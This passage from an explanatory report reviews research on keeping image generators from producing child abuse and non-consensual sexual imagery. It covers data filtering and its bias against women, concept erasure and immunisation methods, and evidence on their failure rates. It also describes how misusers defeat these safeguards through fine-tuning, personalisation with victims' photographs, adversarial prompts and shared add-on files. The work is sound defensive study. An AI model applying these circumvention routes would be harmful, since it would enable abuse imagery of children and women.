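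The test pictures came from two collections of captioned web images, CC3M and LAION-Face. People had labelled about 10,000 pictures from CC3M and 2,000 from LAION-Face. The table shows the method that found the most children in each category.

| Dataset | What the software examined | Children found | Child-free pictures wrongly flagged | Share of flagged pictures that showed a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
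| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| CC3M | Image | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% | 56.5% |
| LAION-Face | Image | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% |

Searching captions as well as images finds more children but also produces many more false positives. On CC3M, it raised detection by six percentage points and more than tripled the false positives, partly because the keyword search matched terms inside longer words, such as "brat" in "celebration".

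Suppose a developer applies the method that performed best on CC3M to 2 billion pictures, of which 7% show children, as in CC3M. The method would miss 6.1% of those 140 million pictures, leaving about 8.5 million pictures of children in the training data.

The false positives are harder to scale up, because the 35% comes from a sample in which every picture contained people. Across all of CC3M, the method removed 27.2% of the pictures. At that rate, it would remove 544 million of the 2 billion pictures. About 131 million of those would show children and 413 million would not, so the developer would lose about three child-free pictures for every picture of a child removed. Another 8.5 million pictures of children would remain in the training data.

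Checking the pictures is also slow. Creţu and colleagues calculate that checking 2 billion pictures one after another would take between 10 years with the best CC3M method and 476 years with the best LAION-Face method. Developers can divide the work among many processors, though commercial services may limit how fast they accept pictures. The researchers could not afford the best method for LAION-Face, which would have cost an estimated $23,400, so they used the CC3M method instead. Eight high-end graphics processors took nine days to label 34 million pictures with it. The method found only 87.3% of the pictures of children and left roughly 519,000 in the data.

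Labelling 2 billion pictures would cost around $2 million at the researchers' price of about a tenth of a cent each. A large AI company can afford that, but a university or a small nonprofit probably can't. Spending more would still leave some children undetected, since even the most expensive method missed 7.6% of the children in LAION-Face.

Models trained on filtered data also lose some harmless abilities. The models Creţu and colleagues trained were worse at depicting playgrounds and less likely to produce young women when prompted for "woman" or "mother".

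### How sexual-content filters treat women

Filters for sexual content also make mistakes, and these affect women more than men. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on artworks and found that two wrongly flagged pictures of women significantly more often than pictures of men. This is direct evidence of bias, though only for art. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), a study of how image models depict people, cites Mauro and Schellmann's finding that such filters tend to flag more images of women than of men as sexually suggestive.

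Classifiers may also give pictures of women higher scores for sexual content because the web contains more sexualised pictures of women. *Large image datasets* (2020) averaged these scores for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a research collection of about 1.3 million pictures. Categories dominated by young women had the highest averages. Those averages may partly reflect this bias, but they also led the researchers to real violations of women's privacy. The bikini category, which averaged 0.859 out of 1, contained 24 pictures that the researchers confirmed were voyeuristic shots taken on beaches.

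The imbalance is worse for some groups of women. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* cites a Bloomberg finding that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms. An accurate filter would remove many of the pictures with such captions, leaving the model with fewer pictures of Latina women, and a biased filter would remove harmless ones as well.

A stricter filter cut-off keeps more intimate pictures of women out of the training data, but it also removes more ordinary pictures of them, so the model may depict women less well. Developers can reduce this loss by having people label a sample of pictures, comparing the filter's false positive rates for women and men, and correcting the filter before choosing a cut-off. They could also replace some of the lost pictures with lawful pictures of women from trusted sources.

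Developers may also face pressure to loosen their safeguards. Stability AI excluded images with high sexual-content scores when it trained Stable Diffusion 2. In July 2026, plaintiffs in a class action against xAI added Stability AI as a defendant, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026). They allege that the company trained the first Stable Diffusion on data that included explicit material and released it without adequate safeguards. They also allege that the company later rolled back stronger guardrails because users complained.

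## Whether filtered training data keeps a model from producing the harm

Even the best available software misses some pictures of children when a developer filters them out of a training set. The harm these pictures can do depends on how many examples a model needs to learn to depict a child, and on whether it can combine the child with something it learned from pictures of adults. Researchers have measured both, using harmless concepts in place of illegal ones.

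### How few examples concept fusion needs

Image generators are useful in large part because of concept fusion. A model can draw a giraffe in a raincoat because it learned giraffes from some pictures and raincoats from others.

Kale and colleagues trained small image generators on celebrity portraits chosen so that some people had blonde hair and others wore glasses, but nobody had both. The models still produced blonde people wearing glasses.

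The researchers then kept about 4,000 portraits of blonde people without glasses and varied the number of portraits of other people with glasses from 64 to 4,000. With 750 portraits of people with glasses, about 0.1% of the generated pictures showed a blonde person with glasses. With 1,000, the share was 1.5%. The 250 extra portraits reduced the number of queries to success, Q, from about 3,000 to about 200. This sharp threshold offers some hope for imperfect filtering, since a developer who kept the number of examples below it would make the combination very rare.

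A second test weakens that hope. In the first, the researchers measured what the models tended to produce without much steering. In the second, they used a stronger sampling method to measure what the models could produce, and black hair instead of blonde. With only 64 portraits with glasses in the training data, the combination appeared in about 9% of pictures. With 250, it appeared in 27%, a Q of 10. The change of hair colour makes the comparison less exact, but it is unlikely to explain a difference this large. People who misuse models steer them deliberately, so a developer who measures only what a model produces by default will overestimate the protection that filtering provides.

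These portraits were just 128 pixels wide, and the models only had to alter details of a face. Kale and colleagues leave open how the threshold changes in larger models.

### Models trained without most pictures of children

Creţu and colleagues ran a larger test on the two datasets they had used to compare child detectors, with 2.3 million pictures from CC3M and 34.3 million from LAION-Face. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on those left after filtering. All the models used the architecture of the first Stable Diffusion. The two models in each pair also shared the same training procedure, starting weights and order of data, so any difference between them should come from the filter.

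They trained only the denoising network from scratch and reused an existing text encoder and decoder, as developers usually do. The text encoder had probably learned what words for children mean, because nobody had filtered children out of its own training data.

The filter left roughly 9,800 pictures of children in CC3M, or 0.6% of the remaining pictures, and about 2% in LAION-Face.

The researchers then tried to generate a child wearing glasses, their legal substitute for CSAM. Glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether they look like a child. The researchers recruited 1,135 people online to judge 2,400 generated pictures. At least three people rated each picture on a seven-point scale, from very confident that it did not show a child wearing glasses to very confident that it did. A rating counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident that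 it did. Each rater saw pictures from only one experiment, so that nobody judged a filtered model by comparing it with an unfiltered one.

In simple prompting, the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, while in optimised prompting, software revised a prompt in response to the pictures that the prompt produced. The table includes results for models that the researchers fine-tuned after filtering. Its last two columns show how much older the children looked than those from the unfiltered model, after adjusting for picture style and quality.

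| Model and prompting | Q, CC3M | Q, LAION-Face | Years older, CC3M | Years older, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, simple | About 2 | Probably about 2 | – | – |
| Filtered, simple | 12 | 9 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Filtered, optimised | 9 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Filtered and fine-tuned, simple | One more than unfiltered | Same as unfiltered | 2.6 | 3.3 |

Creţu and colleagues plot the values for the unfiltered models but don't give the numbers. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), an account published by Creţu's research centre, reports that filtering increases the number of queries needed by up to 10, which implies a figure of about 2 for CC3M. Raters were about as confident in the pictures from the unfiltered LAION-Face model as in those from the unfiltered CC3M model, so its Q was probably similar.

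At a Q of 2, at least 78% of pictures succeed, compared with fewer than a quarter at a Q of 12. The filter therefore prevented more than two-thirds of the successes on CC3M, but a misuser needs only about ten more attempts. Creţu told Koltermann that filtering makes such images harder to generate, "but not hard enough to stop a determined user".

The change in age was larger. Children from the unfiltered models looked between seven and eight years old on average, and those from the filtered models looked about 15 with simple prompting. This may be because the filter mistook teenagers for adults more often than it missed young children, leaving mostly older children in the data. A 15-year-old is still a child, and the shift does little to protect teenage girls, who are frequent targets of image abuse. However, the Q values count a child of any age, so they understate the difficulty for an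 offender who wants pictures of younger children. The filtered LAION-Face model also produced more drawings and dolls when the researchers asked for realistic photographs, which would frustrate some misusers.

### Whether a better filter would be enough

These models were small by commercial standards. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work less well at full scale, because a filter with the same detection rate misses more images of children in a larger dataset, and larger models are better at combining what they have learned.

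Kale and colleagues ask whether removing 99.9% of the unwanted pictures would be enough. In the earlier example of a dataset of 2 billion pictures, such a filter would still miss 140,000 pictures of children. That is about 14 times as many as remained in CC3M, where the model needed only 12 queries, but it would be a far smaller share of the dataset, at less than 0.01%.

It is unclear whether the number or the share matters more. In the experiment with hair and glasses, both rose together. Large developers would need almost perfect detection if the number matters more, but if the share does, a filter much better than today's could help substantially without being perfect.

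Creţu and colleagues suggest finding out which pictures of children a model learns from. A picture may contribute very little if the child is far away or only a hand is visible. Developers could then concentrate on detecting the pictures that contribute more, instead of trying to find every child. Until detection improves, the only way to do much better is to have people check the pictures, which is extremely expensive.

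To see what a perfect filter would achieve, the researchers tested a version of Stable Diffusion on a concept that could not have been in its training data. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after the model was trained. They tried the character's name and 20 written descriptions, using each description five times. None of the pictures showed Sprigatito. These failures, about 100 in total, support a claim that Q is at least 100 for that kind of prompting, which is much better than the filtered models achieved.

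They then fine-tuned the model on pictures of Sprigatito and asked for the character wearing glasses. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for a small cat, so the model might have been drawing on what it had learned about cats. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with the letters of the name scrambled. At first the model could place the renamed character in a forest but could not reliably add glasses, though it could after more extensive fine-tuning. Under the two names, 87 and 85 of 100 pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses, which gives a Q of 2 for both.

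The test is informative about fine-tuning, but it may overstate how well perfect filtering defends against prompts. A child looks much more like an adult than Sprigatito looks like anything in the training data, so a model trained without images of children might still be able to depict one when prompted for a small, young-looking person. Only one researcher labelled the pictures, although a cartoon character is much easier to recognise than a person's age.

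### Fine-tuning and personalisation

Misusers who can change a model's weights can fine-tune it instead of querying it repeatedly until it happens to produce the image they want. Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on a small set of ordinary pictures of children, which took 16 minutes on one graphics processor. The fine-tuned model then needed only one more query than the unfiltered model on CC3M, and no more on LAION-Face.

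The researchers did not choose pictures of children wearing glasses for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning restored the model's concept of a child, which the model then combined with glasses through concept fusion. Laws against possessing abuse images therefore cannot prevent this kind of fine-tuning, because it doesn't require such images.

Personalisation is a kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model what one person looks like. The researchers used photographs of three child actors who had become famous after the datasets were collected, so the models could not have learned their faces from the training data. Filtering made no significant difference to how confident raters were that the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses, or that they showed the right child.

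This result rests on much less evidence than the others. The researchers thought it unethical to show identifiable children to strangers without consent, so five internal raters judged only 120 pictures. Such a small sample could miss a moderate effect. Still, the finding makes sense, because people who misuse the model give it photographs that supply what the filter removed from its training data. Many victims of image abuse know the person responsible, who can easily find photographs of them online.

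For open models, Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filtering offers no protection. For closed ones, they call the protection limited.

### What the filtered models lost

Some pictures of parents, toys and playgrounds also show children, so a child filter removes those pictures too. To measure the side effects, Creţu and colleagues prompted each model 50 times with the word "woman", "mother" or "playground" and had people rate the results.

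Pictures of a "mother" changed the most. The women looked about 12 years older on CC3M and nine years older on LAION-Face, and the babies who had often appeared beside them were gone, as intended. On CC3M, raters were more confident that the pictures showed a woman, perhaps because the concept was simpler for the model to learn without children. The researchers also noticed more mothers with head coverings but did not measure this.

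For "woman", the age did not change significantly on either dataset. But the filtered LAION-Face model produced more paintings and other stylised pictures, which suggests that it was less able to generate realistic photographs of women.

Filtering made playgrounds much harder to produce for models trained on LAION-Face, but not significantly harder for models trained on CC3M. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and a face in a playground usually belongs to a child, so the filter probably removed most of the playgrounds. More than half the pictures in CC3M contain no people, so enough empty playgrounds seem to have remained for the model to learn from.

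These losses might come from the filter's many false positives rather than from removing pictures of children. To test this, the researchers trained two more models using filters that wrongly flagged far fewer pictures. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older. On CC3M, they still looked almost 14 years older, and playgrounds became significantly harder to produce. A more precise filter therefore does not reliably remove the side effects.

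A standard measure of overall image quality showed almost none of these changes. It compares large groups of generated and real pictures, so changes to a few concepts barely affect the average. A developer who relies on it could unknowingly release a model that depicts mothers as grandmothers. The filter also mostly distorts depictions of women, whom it is not meant to affect.

### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

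Creţu and colleagues filtered children out of the training data. The best evidence on filtering sexual content comes from Stable Diffusion, whose commercial developer changed its filtering policy between releases. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared three generations of the model by searching Civitai, where people share models they have fine-tuned.

Stability AI excluded images with high sexual-content scores from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.x, but not for 1.x. It did not disclose whether it filtered the data for XL, but Kamachee and colleagues believe it went back to including sexual content after users complained. The first four columns below come from their study. The last column is the number of sexual models divided by the ratio.

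| Version | First release | Models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per non-sexual model | Implied number of non-sexual models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | August 2022 | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 76,000 |
| 2.x | November 2022 | 186 | 0.20 | About 930 |
| XL | July 2023 | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 28,000 |

Searches for sexual images showed a similar pattern. Three search terms returned at least 179,000 results for 1.x, 128 for 2.x and at least 300,000 for XL. The same picture can appear under several terms, but double counting cannot explain why 1.x and XL each had more than a thousand times as many results as 2.x.

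The drop from 37,075 sexual models to 186 overstates the effect of filtering, because most of it came from people abandoning version 2.x altogether. Between 1.x and 2.x, the number of sexual models fell by a factor of about 200, but the number of non-sexual models also fell, by a factor of about 80. Sexual models therefore became only about two and a half times rarer relative to non-sexual ones.

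The size of the filter's effect depends on why users left. Some said that version 2.x could not generate sexual content, and if that is why they left, the filter caused their departure. But users also complained that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the architecture and the community's preferences may have contributed. If the filter caused none of the general decline, it had an effect of about a factor of two and a half, and if it caused all of the decline, the factor was closer to 200. The data are not enough to determine where the true effect lies between these figures.

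The return of sexual models with XL strengthens the case that filtering has an effect, because usage fell when filtering began and rose again when it apparently stopped. The comparison would be more convincing if Stability AI had said what was in XL's training data.

The counts also include far more than abuse, such as sexual images of invented adults, some of them cartoons. Kamachee and colleagues assume that models used more for sexual content in general are also used more for non-consensual images, since searching for the abuse itself would raise legal and ethical problems. The assumption is reasonable for comparing models, because the same abilities serve both purposes, but it doesn't allow an estimate of how many women were targeted.

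The comparison establishes that people who wanted sexual images strongly preferred models whose training data contained them. The counts don't show that total abuse fell, because version 1.x remained available and anyone disappointed by 2.x could keep using it.

Filtering alone does not guarantee even that. Other researchers, cited by Creţu and colleagues, found that version 2.x could still generate sexually explicit pictures. Alibaba said it filtered all the training data for one of its open video models by sexual-content score. Yet that model's family made up 62% of the search results for sexual video models on Civitai and an archive of the site, compared with 41% of the results for non-sexual ones. Alibaba described the filter in one sentence of its technical report and did not answer the researchers' questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cut-off was too loose or whether users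 restored the model's ability to generate sexual content by fine-tuning it.

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is a more encouraging case. OpenAI filtered sexual content from the model's training data, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make intimate images of particular people. But OpenAI also kept the weights closed, blocked prompts and suspended accounts, so we don't know how much the filter contributed.

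### Filtering text for language models

Filtering has withstood fine-tuning much better in language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from training data and then tried to teach the resulting models the removed material.

The researchers first searched each document for terms from a blocklist. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in without further checks. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all the rest. In another, they ran a classifier on some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the models. Filtering text takes much less computing power than filtering images because a simple word search can clear most of the text.

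O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models resisted relearning this material even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Kale and colleagues also cite Maini and colleagues as evidence that filtering can reduce harmful abilities in language models.

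Creţu and colleagues undid their image filter in 16 minutes. One reason for the contrast is probably how thorough the filters were. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much so that they would miss as little as possible, whereas the image filter left thousands of children in the training images. But thoroughness can't be the whole explanation, since fine-tuning also defeated the simulated perfect filter.

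The kind of content removed seems to matter more. Expertise in biology consists of many separate facts, and learning some doesn't supply the others. A child's appearance is a single visual concept, closely related to the adults a model already knows. Once a model has learned that concept, it can combine it with any setting it can depict, which is called concept fusion. If this explanation is right, sexual content would also be fairly easy to restore, because bodies and poses follow regular patterns that a model can learn from examples.

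The same reasoning suggests that the results for biology provide little evidence about chatbots that write sexual text involving minors, because such text needs no specialist knowledge. A model trained on ordinary writing about children and ordinary writing about sex has what it needs to produce such text, and filtering out either kind of writing would make the model useless for sex education or for supporting survivors of abuse.

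The study also found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences tested, including filtering combined with later safety training, withstood fine-tuning followed by this kind of help. The same weakness applies to image editing. The user supplies the victim's photograph, so filtering can target only the model's ability to depict nudity or sex.

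### Determined and casual misusers

Someone willing to spend an afternoon fine-tuning a model can defeat every image filter described here. Kamachee and colleagues argue that filtering is still worthwhile because many people who make intimate images of others would not go to that trouble. A substantial fraction are teenagers with few technical skills, who may give up if the first tool they try cannot produce a nude image of a classmate.

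Kamachee and colleagues use research on online piracy to answer the usual objection that one company's restraint changes nothing because models trained on sexual content are already in circulation. Removing links to pirated films from search results was a small obstacle, since anyone who looked hard enough could still find the films, but it changed what casual users did and increased legal sales by 11% to 14%.

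The comparison with film piracy is better evidence for the general point than for the size of the effect. A person who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but nobody sells a lawful version of an intimate picture of a classmate. Some casual misusers would therefore stop, while others might search longer than a film viewer would. The history of Stable Diffusion fits both possibilities. People could have fine-tuned sexual content back into version 2.x. Few did, but they had an unfiltered version to return to. Filtering will deter more people if the other popular models are filtered too.

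The effect of filtering also depends on the kind of obstacle it creates. Raising Q from 2 to 12 barely inconveniences someone with an open model, who can leave it to generate a dozen pictures. A filter that makes prompting fail altogether is much harder to get around, because the misuser then has to collect pictures, run training software and judge the results. Creţu and colleagues warn that this is also becoming easier, since some websites personalise a model with one click. People can also share the add-on files that such training produces. Civitai reported that its users trained 446,000 of these files in 2024, and anyone who downloads one that restores a missing ability doesn't have to do the training themselves.

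On a hosted service, even a modest increase in Q can be useful because every attempt risks detection. If the operator's checks had a 10% chance of catching each attempt, someone who made two attempts would be caught 19% of the time, and someone who made 12 would be caught 72% of the time. The filter would give the operator of a closed model several more chances to notice the misuse and suspend the account, even though a user of an open model can ignore the same filter.

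## Removing or separating concepts inside the model

Filtering the training data only protects models that a developer hasn't trained yet. If a finished model produces nudity, retraining it on filtered data takes a lot of computation. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 processor-hours. Concept erasure, which alters a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, takes less computation.

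Concept erasure is a branch of machine unlearning. Traditional unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training examples. That doesn't suit nudity, because nobody can identify which of billions of pictures the model learned the concept from, so erasure starts from the concept's name instead.

### Training the model away from a concept

A diffusion model's estimate of the noise in a picture depends on the prompt. The difference between its estimate for "nudity" and its estimate for a blank prompt shows the direction in which the word shifts the picture. Gandikota and colleagues train a copy of the model to shift the picture in the opposite direction when given that word.

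Let p₀(x) be the probability that the original model gives to a picture x, and p₀(x|c) the probability it gives to x when the prompt is the concept c. The new model should make a picture less likely the more clearly it shows c:

p(x|c) ∝ p₀(x) / p₀(c|x)ᵏ

Here p₀(c|x) is the probability that x shows c, and k sets the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, p₀(c|x) is proportional to p₀(x|c)/p₀(x). Taking logarithms, and then the gradient ∇ (the direction in which a quantity rises fastest), gives

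∇log p(x|c) = ∇log p₀(x) − k[∇log p₀(x|c) − ∇log p₀(x)]

Subtracting noise moves a picture towards more probable ones, so the noise estimate is proportional to minus the gradient. Replacing each gradient with the matching estimate gives the training target:

e(x,c) := e₀(x) − k[e₀(x,c) − e₀(x)]

Here, x is a partly denoised picture, e₀(x) is the original model's noise estimate with no prompt, e₀(x,c) is its estimate when prompted with c, and e(x,c) is the estimate the new model learns to give for the same prompt. All three estimates also depend on the noise level, which the formula omits for brevity.

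Suppose the original model estimates 0.20 for one pixel without a prompt and 0.50 with the prompt "nudity", so the word adds 0.30. With k = 1, the target is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, so the new model moves the pixel as far away from nudity as the original moved it towards nudity. With k = 3, the target is −0.70. With k = 0, the target is 0.20, and the word would have no effect.

Training needs no collected images. The copy generates a partly denoised picture from the word, and the frozen original estimates the picture's noise with and without the word. The software then adjusts the copy's weights to move its noise estimate towards the target. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times, using one picture each time.

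The choice of which weights to change also matters. Cross-attention layers feed the prompt into the picture. Changing only those layers works well for removing an artist's style, which usually appears when somebody names the artist. Nudity can appear without anyone asking for it, so to remove it the researchers changed the other layers of the denoising network.

### Editing the model in one calculation

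Closed-form editing needs no training steps. It changes layers that multiply the encoded prompt by a grid of weights, W. Let c be the encoded word "nudity", b the encoded blank prompt, and d any word that should keep its meaning. The developer looks for new weights W′ such that

W′c ≈ Wb and W′d ≈ Wd

The word "nudity" then has roughly the same effect as a blank prompt, while other words work as before. Because these layers only multiply, algebra gives the best compromise directly, as it does when fitting a straight line to a set of points. One such method is Unified Concept Editing (UCE). *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 ways to suppress sexual and violent content, including UCE.

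Both approaches differ from retraining on well-filtered data, which keeps the model from ever learning from the sexual pictures. A model with an erased concept has already learned from them. The edit changes how it responds to a prompt, but much of what it learned may survive elsewhere in the weights.

In tests with ordinary prompts, erasure can still do better than retraining on filtered data. Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 prompts through several models and counted the pictures in which a detector found exposed body parts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796, the retrained version 2.0 produced 417, and version 1.4 after erasure produced 134. The short edit therefore reduced the number of such pictures by 83%, compared with 48% for the expensive retraining. Part of that gap may be due to Stability AI's loose filtering of the data and other differences between the two versions.

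### How much nudity remains

A model edited to remove a concept can still produce it from some starting noise. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) generated 20 pictures for each of 200 prompts that ask for nudity, changing only the starting noise. The table shows how many of the 4,000 pictures a nudity detector flagged for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and several edited versions. Q, the number of queries to success, is calculated from those counts. The last column scores how well pictures match harmless prompts such as "a person", and higher is better.

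| Version of the model | Pictures showing nudity | Q | Match to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3,408 | 2 | 0.247 |
| UCE, the closed-form edit | 1,339 | 8 | 0.241 |
| ESD, Gandikota and colleagues' method | 510 | 22 | 0.221 |
| ACE | 491 | 23 | 0.236 |
| SalUn | 88 | 135 | 0.200 |
| ESD with targeted noise | 201 | 59 | 0.223 |
| ACE with targeted noise | 60 | 199 | 0.243 |

To stop nudity from returning when somebody edits an existing picture, ACE changes the model's estimates both with and without a prompt. SalUn finds the weights that respond most to unsafe images and retrains them to link the unsafe concept with safe images.

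Ordinary erasure draws its starting noise at random, so many training steps go to pictures that contain no nudity. The researchers' own improvement, targeted noise, tries 20 starting points, scores the resulting pictures with the nudity detector NudeNet, and trains on the four with the highest scores. This cut ACE's failures by 88%. NudeNet's own training data included abuse images. The researchers counted failures with a different detector, and people who checked 2,000 pictures per method largely agreed with it.

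The values of Q are averages over many prompts, so someone who finds a prompt on which the erasure works badly will need fewer attempts. Testing each prompt only once could also mislead a developer. In the study, prompts that passed such a test after the UCE edit still produced nudity in a quarter of the pictures made with other starting noise.

Adversarial prompts are a harder test, because software optimises them to bring the erased concept back. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) built a common test for twelve methods in *eval-unlearn*, because researchers had been using different data and settings. On their *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard*, UCE let nudity through on 6% of ordinary prompts, and on 10% and 8% of prompts in two adversarial sets. Concept Ablation failed on 20% of ordinary prompts, and on 20% and 50% of the adversarial ones. AdvUnlearn, which trains against such prompts, failed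 on none of the prompts in one adversarial set but on a quarter of those in the other.

These percentages are rough. The scores move in steps of about a tenth or a twelfth, which suggests each adversarial set contained only around a dozen prompts. No failures in a dozen attempts would support a Q of only about 12. ESD had no failures on the leaderboard but failed on about 13% of pictures in the larger study. Its image quality on the leaderboard was also far worse than most other methods', so it may have avoided failures by damaging the pictures.

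Erased concepts can sometimes be recovered without optimised prompts. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) compared five erasure methods on more than 200 concepts, including dogs, celebrities and unsafe content. Most methods were noticeably worse at suppressing a concept when the prompt described it without naming it. These methods seem to break the link between a word and an image but leave the model able to produce the image.

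Nearly all this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) notes that many earlier methods depend so closely on its structure that developers can't transfer them directly to Z-Image, a newer generator. Progress on other models is uneven, but targeted noise also reduced failures on Stable Diffusion 3 and on FLUX.1, another open model. *UnHype* (2026) did better than the other methods tried on Flux. On Stable Diffusion, after about three hours of training, it reports eight detections of nudity over the 4,703 ordinary prompts, but those prompts give little indication of how well it would work against someone determined to misuse the model.

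### What happens to harmless pictures of people

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) tests for nudity and also counts how often the edited model fails to produce a recognisable person, because a model that can't draw people will pass any nudity test. This is a sensible check for any developer to add.

In Komaei Koma and colleagues' test, SalUn left less nudity than any other method in its original form, but its pictures matched harmless prompts worst. ACE with targeted noise left even less nudity and kept almost all of the original model's score for matching prompts. Changing the strength of a single method can also shift the balance between removing nudity and preserving image quality. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) counted 1,234 exposed body regions in pictures from the unedited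 model and 372 after the UCE edit. The strongest version of its own method left 180, but with worse image quality than a milder version that left 224.

Average scores can hide changes in who appears in the pictures. Wei and colleagues found that erasure shifted images of people towards men and white people, by an amount that varied between methods. Their comparison covered many concepts besides nudity, so it doesn't show how much of the shift comes from removing sexual content. But the shift is worrying for a measure meant to protect women, and data filters do similar harm. A developer should compare pictures of women, men and different ethnic groups before and after erasure.

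Kamachee and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that existing methods make misuse harder without significantly affecting a model's harmless abilities. The best results support this, but the benchmarks show that success depends heavily on the method and its settings.

### Resisting fine-tuning

Gandikota and colleagues hoped that erasure would make a model's weights safe to distribute, because users couldn't switch it off like a filter, but later experiments contradicted this. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning a model from which Van Gogh's style had been erased brought the style back within 100 steps. Nudity also returned quickly. The paper concluded that an attacker could fine-tune the erased model essentially as easily as an ordinary one.

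Their alternative is immunisation, which tries to make a model bad at learning a concept. GIFT alternates between two kinds of training. On safe pictures, the software trains the denoising network normally, to preserve its other abilities. On harmful pictures, it changes the cross-attention layers to minimise

L = −E + βN

E is the model's error in estimating the noise in harmful pictures, and the minus sign means training increases it. N is the distance between the model's internal signals for those pictures and random noise, and β sets N's weight. The second term is included because a model can produce bad outputs while its inner layers still hold useful information about the concept, which fine-tuning could recover.

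An earlier method, IMMA, also blocked relearning, but it damaged the model's ability to learn anything else. Abdalla and colleagues report that a model protected with GIFT kept producing noise or failed pictures through 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images, but could still learn harmless subjects. GIFT also resisted an attempt at fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

This is a promising result from a small experiment. The experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and just 40 sexual images, divided between the defence and the attack. For nudity, the only evidence is sample pictures after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps, with no count of how often the defence failed. The last checkpoint was at 2,500 steps, so the test doesn't show when the defence would break. It also doesn't show whether more images would break it sooner. The results for artistic style suggest that the defence fails gradually.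 GIFT blocked Van Gogh's style completely until about step 600. After that, the model began to imitate its training pictures but couldn't apply the style to new subjects.

In the security game, immunisation raises t₁, the time needed to adapt the model. Nobody has shown that it raises t₁ close to the time needed to train a model from scratch, which is the goal Creţu and colleagues set for open models.

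A related idea is the self-destructing model, whose performance degrades when somebody fine-tunes it for a forbidden purpose. Kale and colleagues trace the idea to Henderson and colleagues, who proposed it for classifiers in 2023, and cite later attempts at something similar with diffusion models. They want researchers to build self-destructing models to counter nudification tools. They also say that defences against LoRA are still lacking. One LoRA experiment with GIFT does little to change that.

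Developers of open video generators appear to make little use of these methods. Kamachee and colleagues examined the technical reports of ten popular generators and found no mention of unlearning or protection against tampering. Most research has used image models, although Kamachee and colleagues think the same methods can be applied to video.

### Keeping concepts in separate parts

Erasure is difficult because a model's knowledge is spread across shared weights. A developer could instead design the model so that sensitive knowledge is stored in a part that is easy to remove. Kale and colleagues point to work by Min and colleagues on language models that look up sensitive material in a separate data store. The main network trains on other text, and the developer can delete documents from the store, or disconnect the store entirely, without retraining the network.

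An image generator built this way might keep its knowledge of adult nudity in a store that only a checked service for adults can reach. The public version couldn't use the store, and a developer releasing the weights could leave it out. Kale and colleagues cite no image generator that separates the concept of children from sexual content in this way.

They also identify several obstacles. The developer must first sort the pictures reliably, which is prone to the same errors as data filtering. The model may get worse at harmless subjects. Some pictures, such as medical images of children, fit both categories. Users could also supply their own reference pictures.

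Researchers have made more progress in separating concepts inside finished image models. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that breaks a model's internal signals into many features, ideally one for each recognisable concept. Software can then suppress the features for nudity while the model generates a picture. On the *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard*, SAeUron, which uses this method, still let nudity through on 10% of ordinary prompts and up to 17% of adversarial ones. It also produced lower-quality images than most methods. According to *UnHype*, training the autoencoder takes more than 24 hours. A more basic problem for open models is that the suppression happens outside the original weights, so a user can run the model without it.

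### Blocking only the combination

For child safety, the ideal model could depict children and, where the developer permits it, adult sexual content, but never combine them. Blocking only the combination is harder than removing either concept. A developer can remove nudity by damaging everything in the model that contributes to it, but blocking the combination requires keeping both abilities intact, and those abilities are enough for concept fusion. There may be no distinct part of the model that produces the combination and could be removed.

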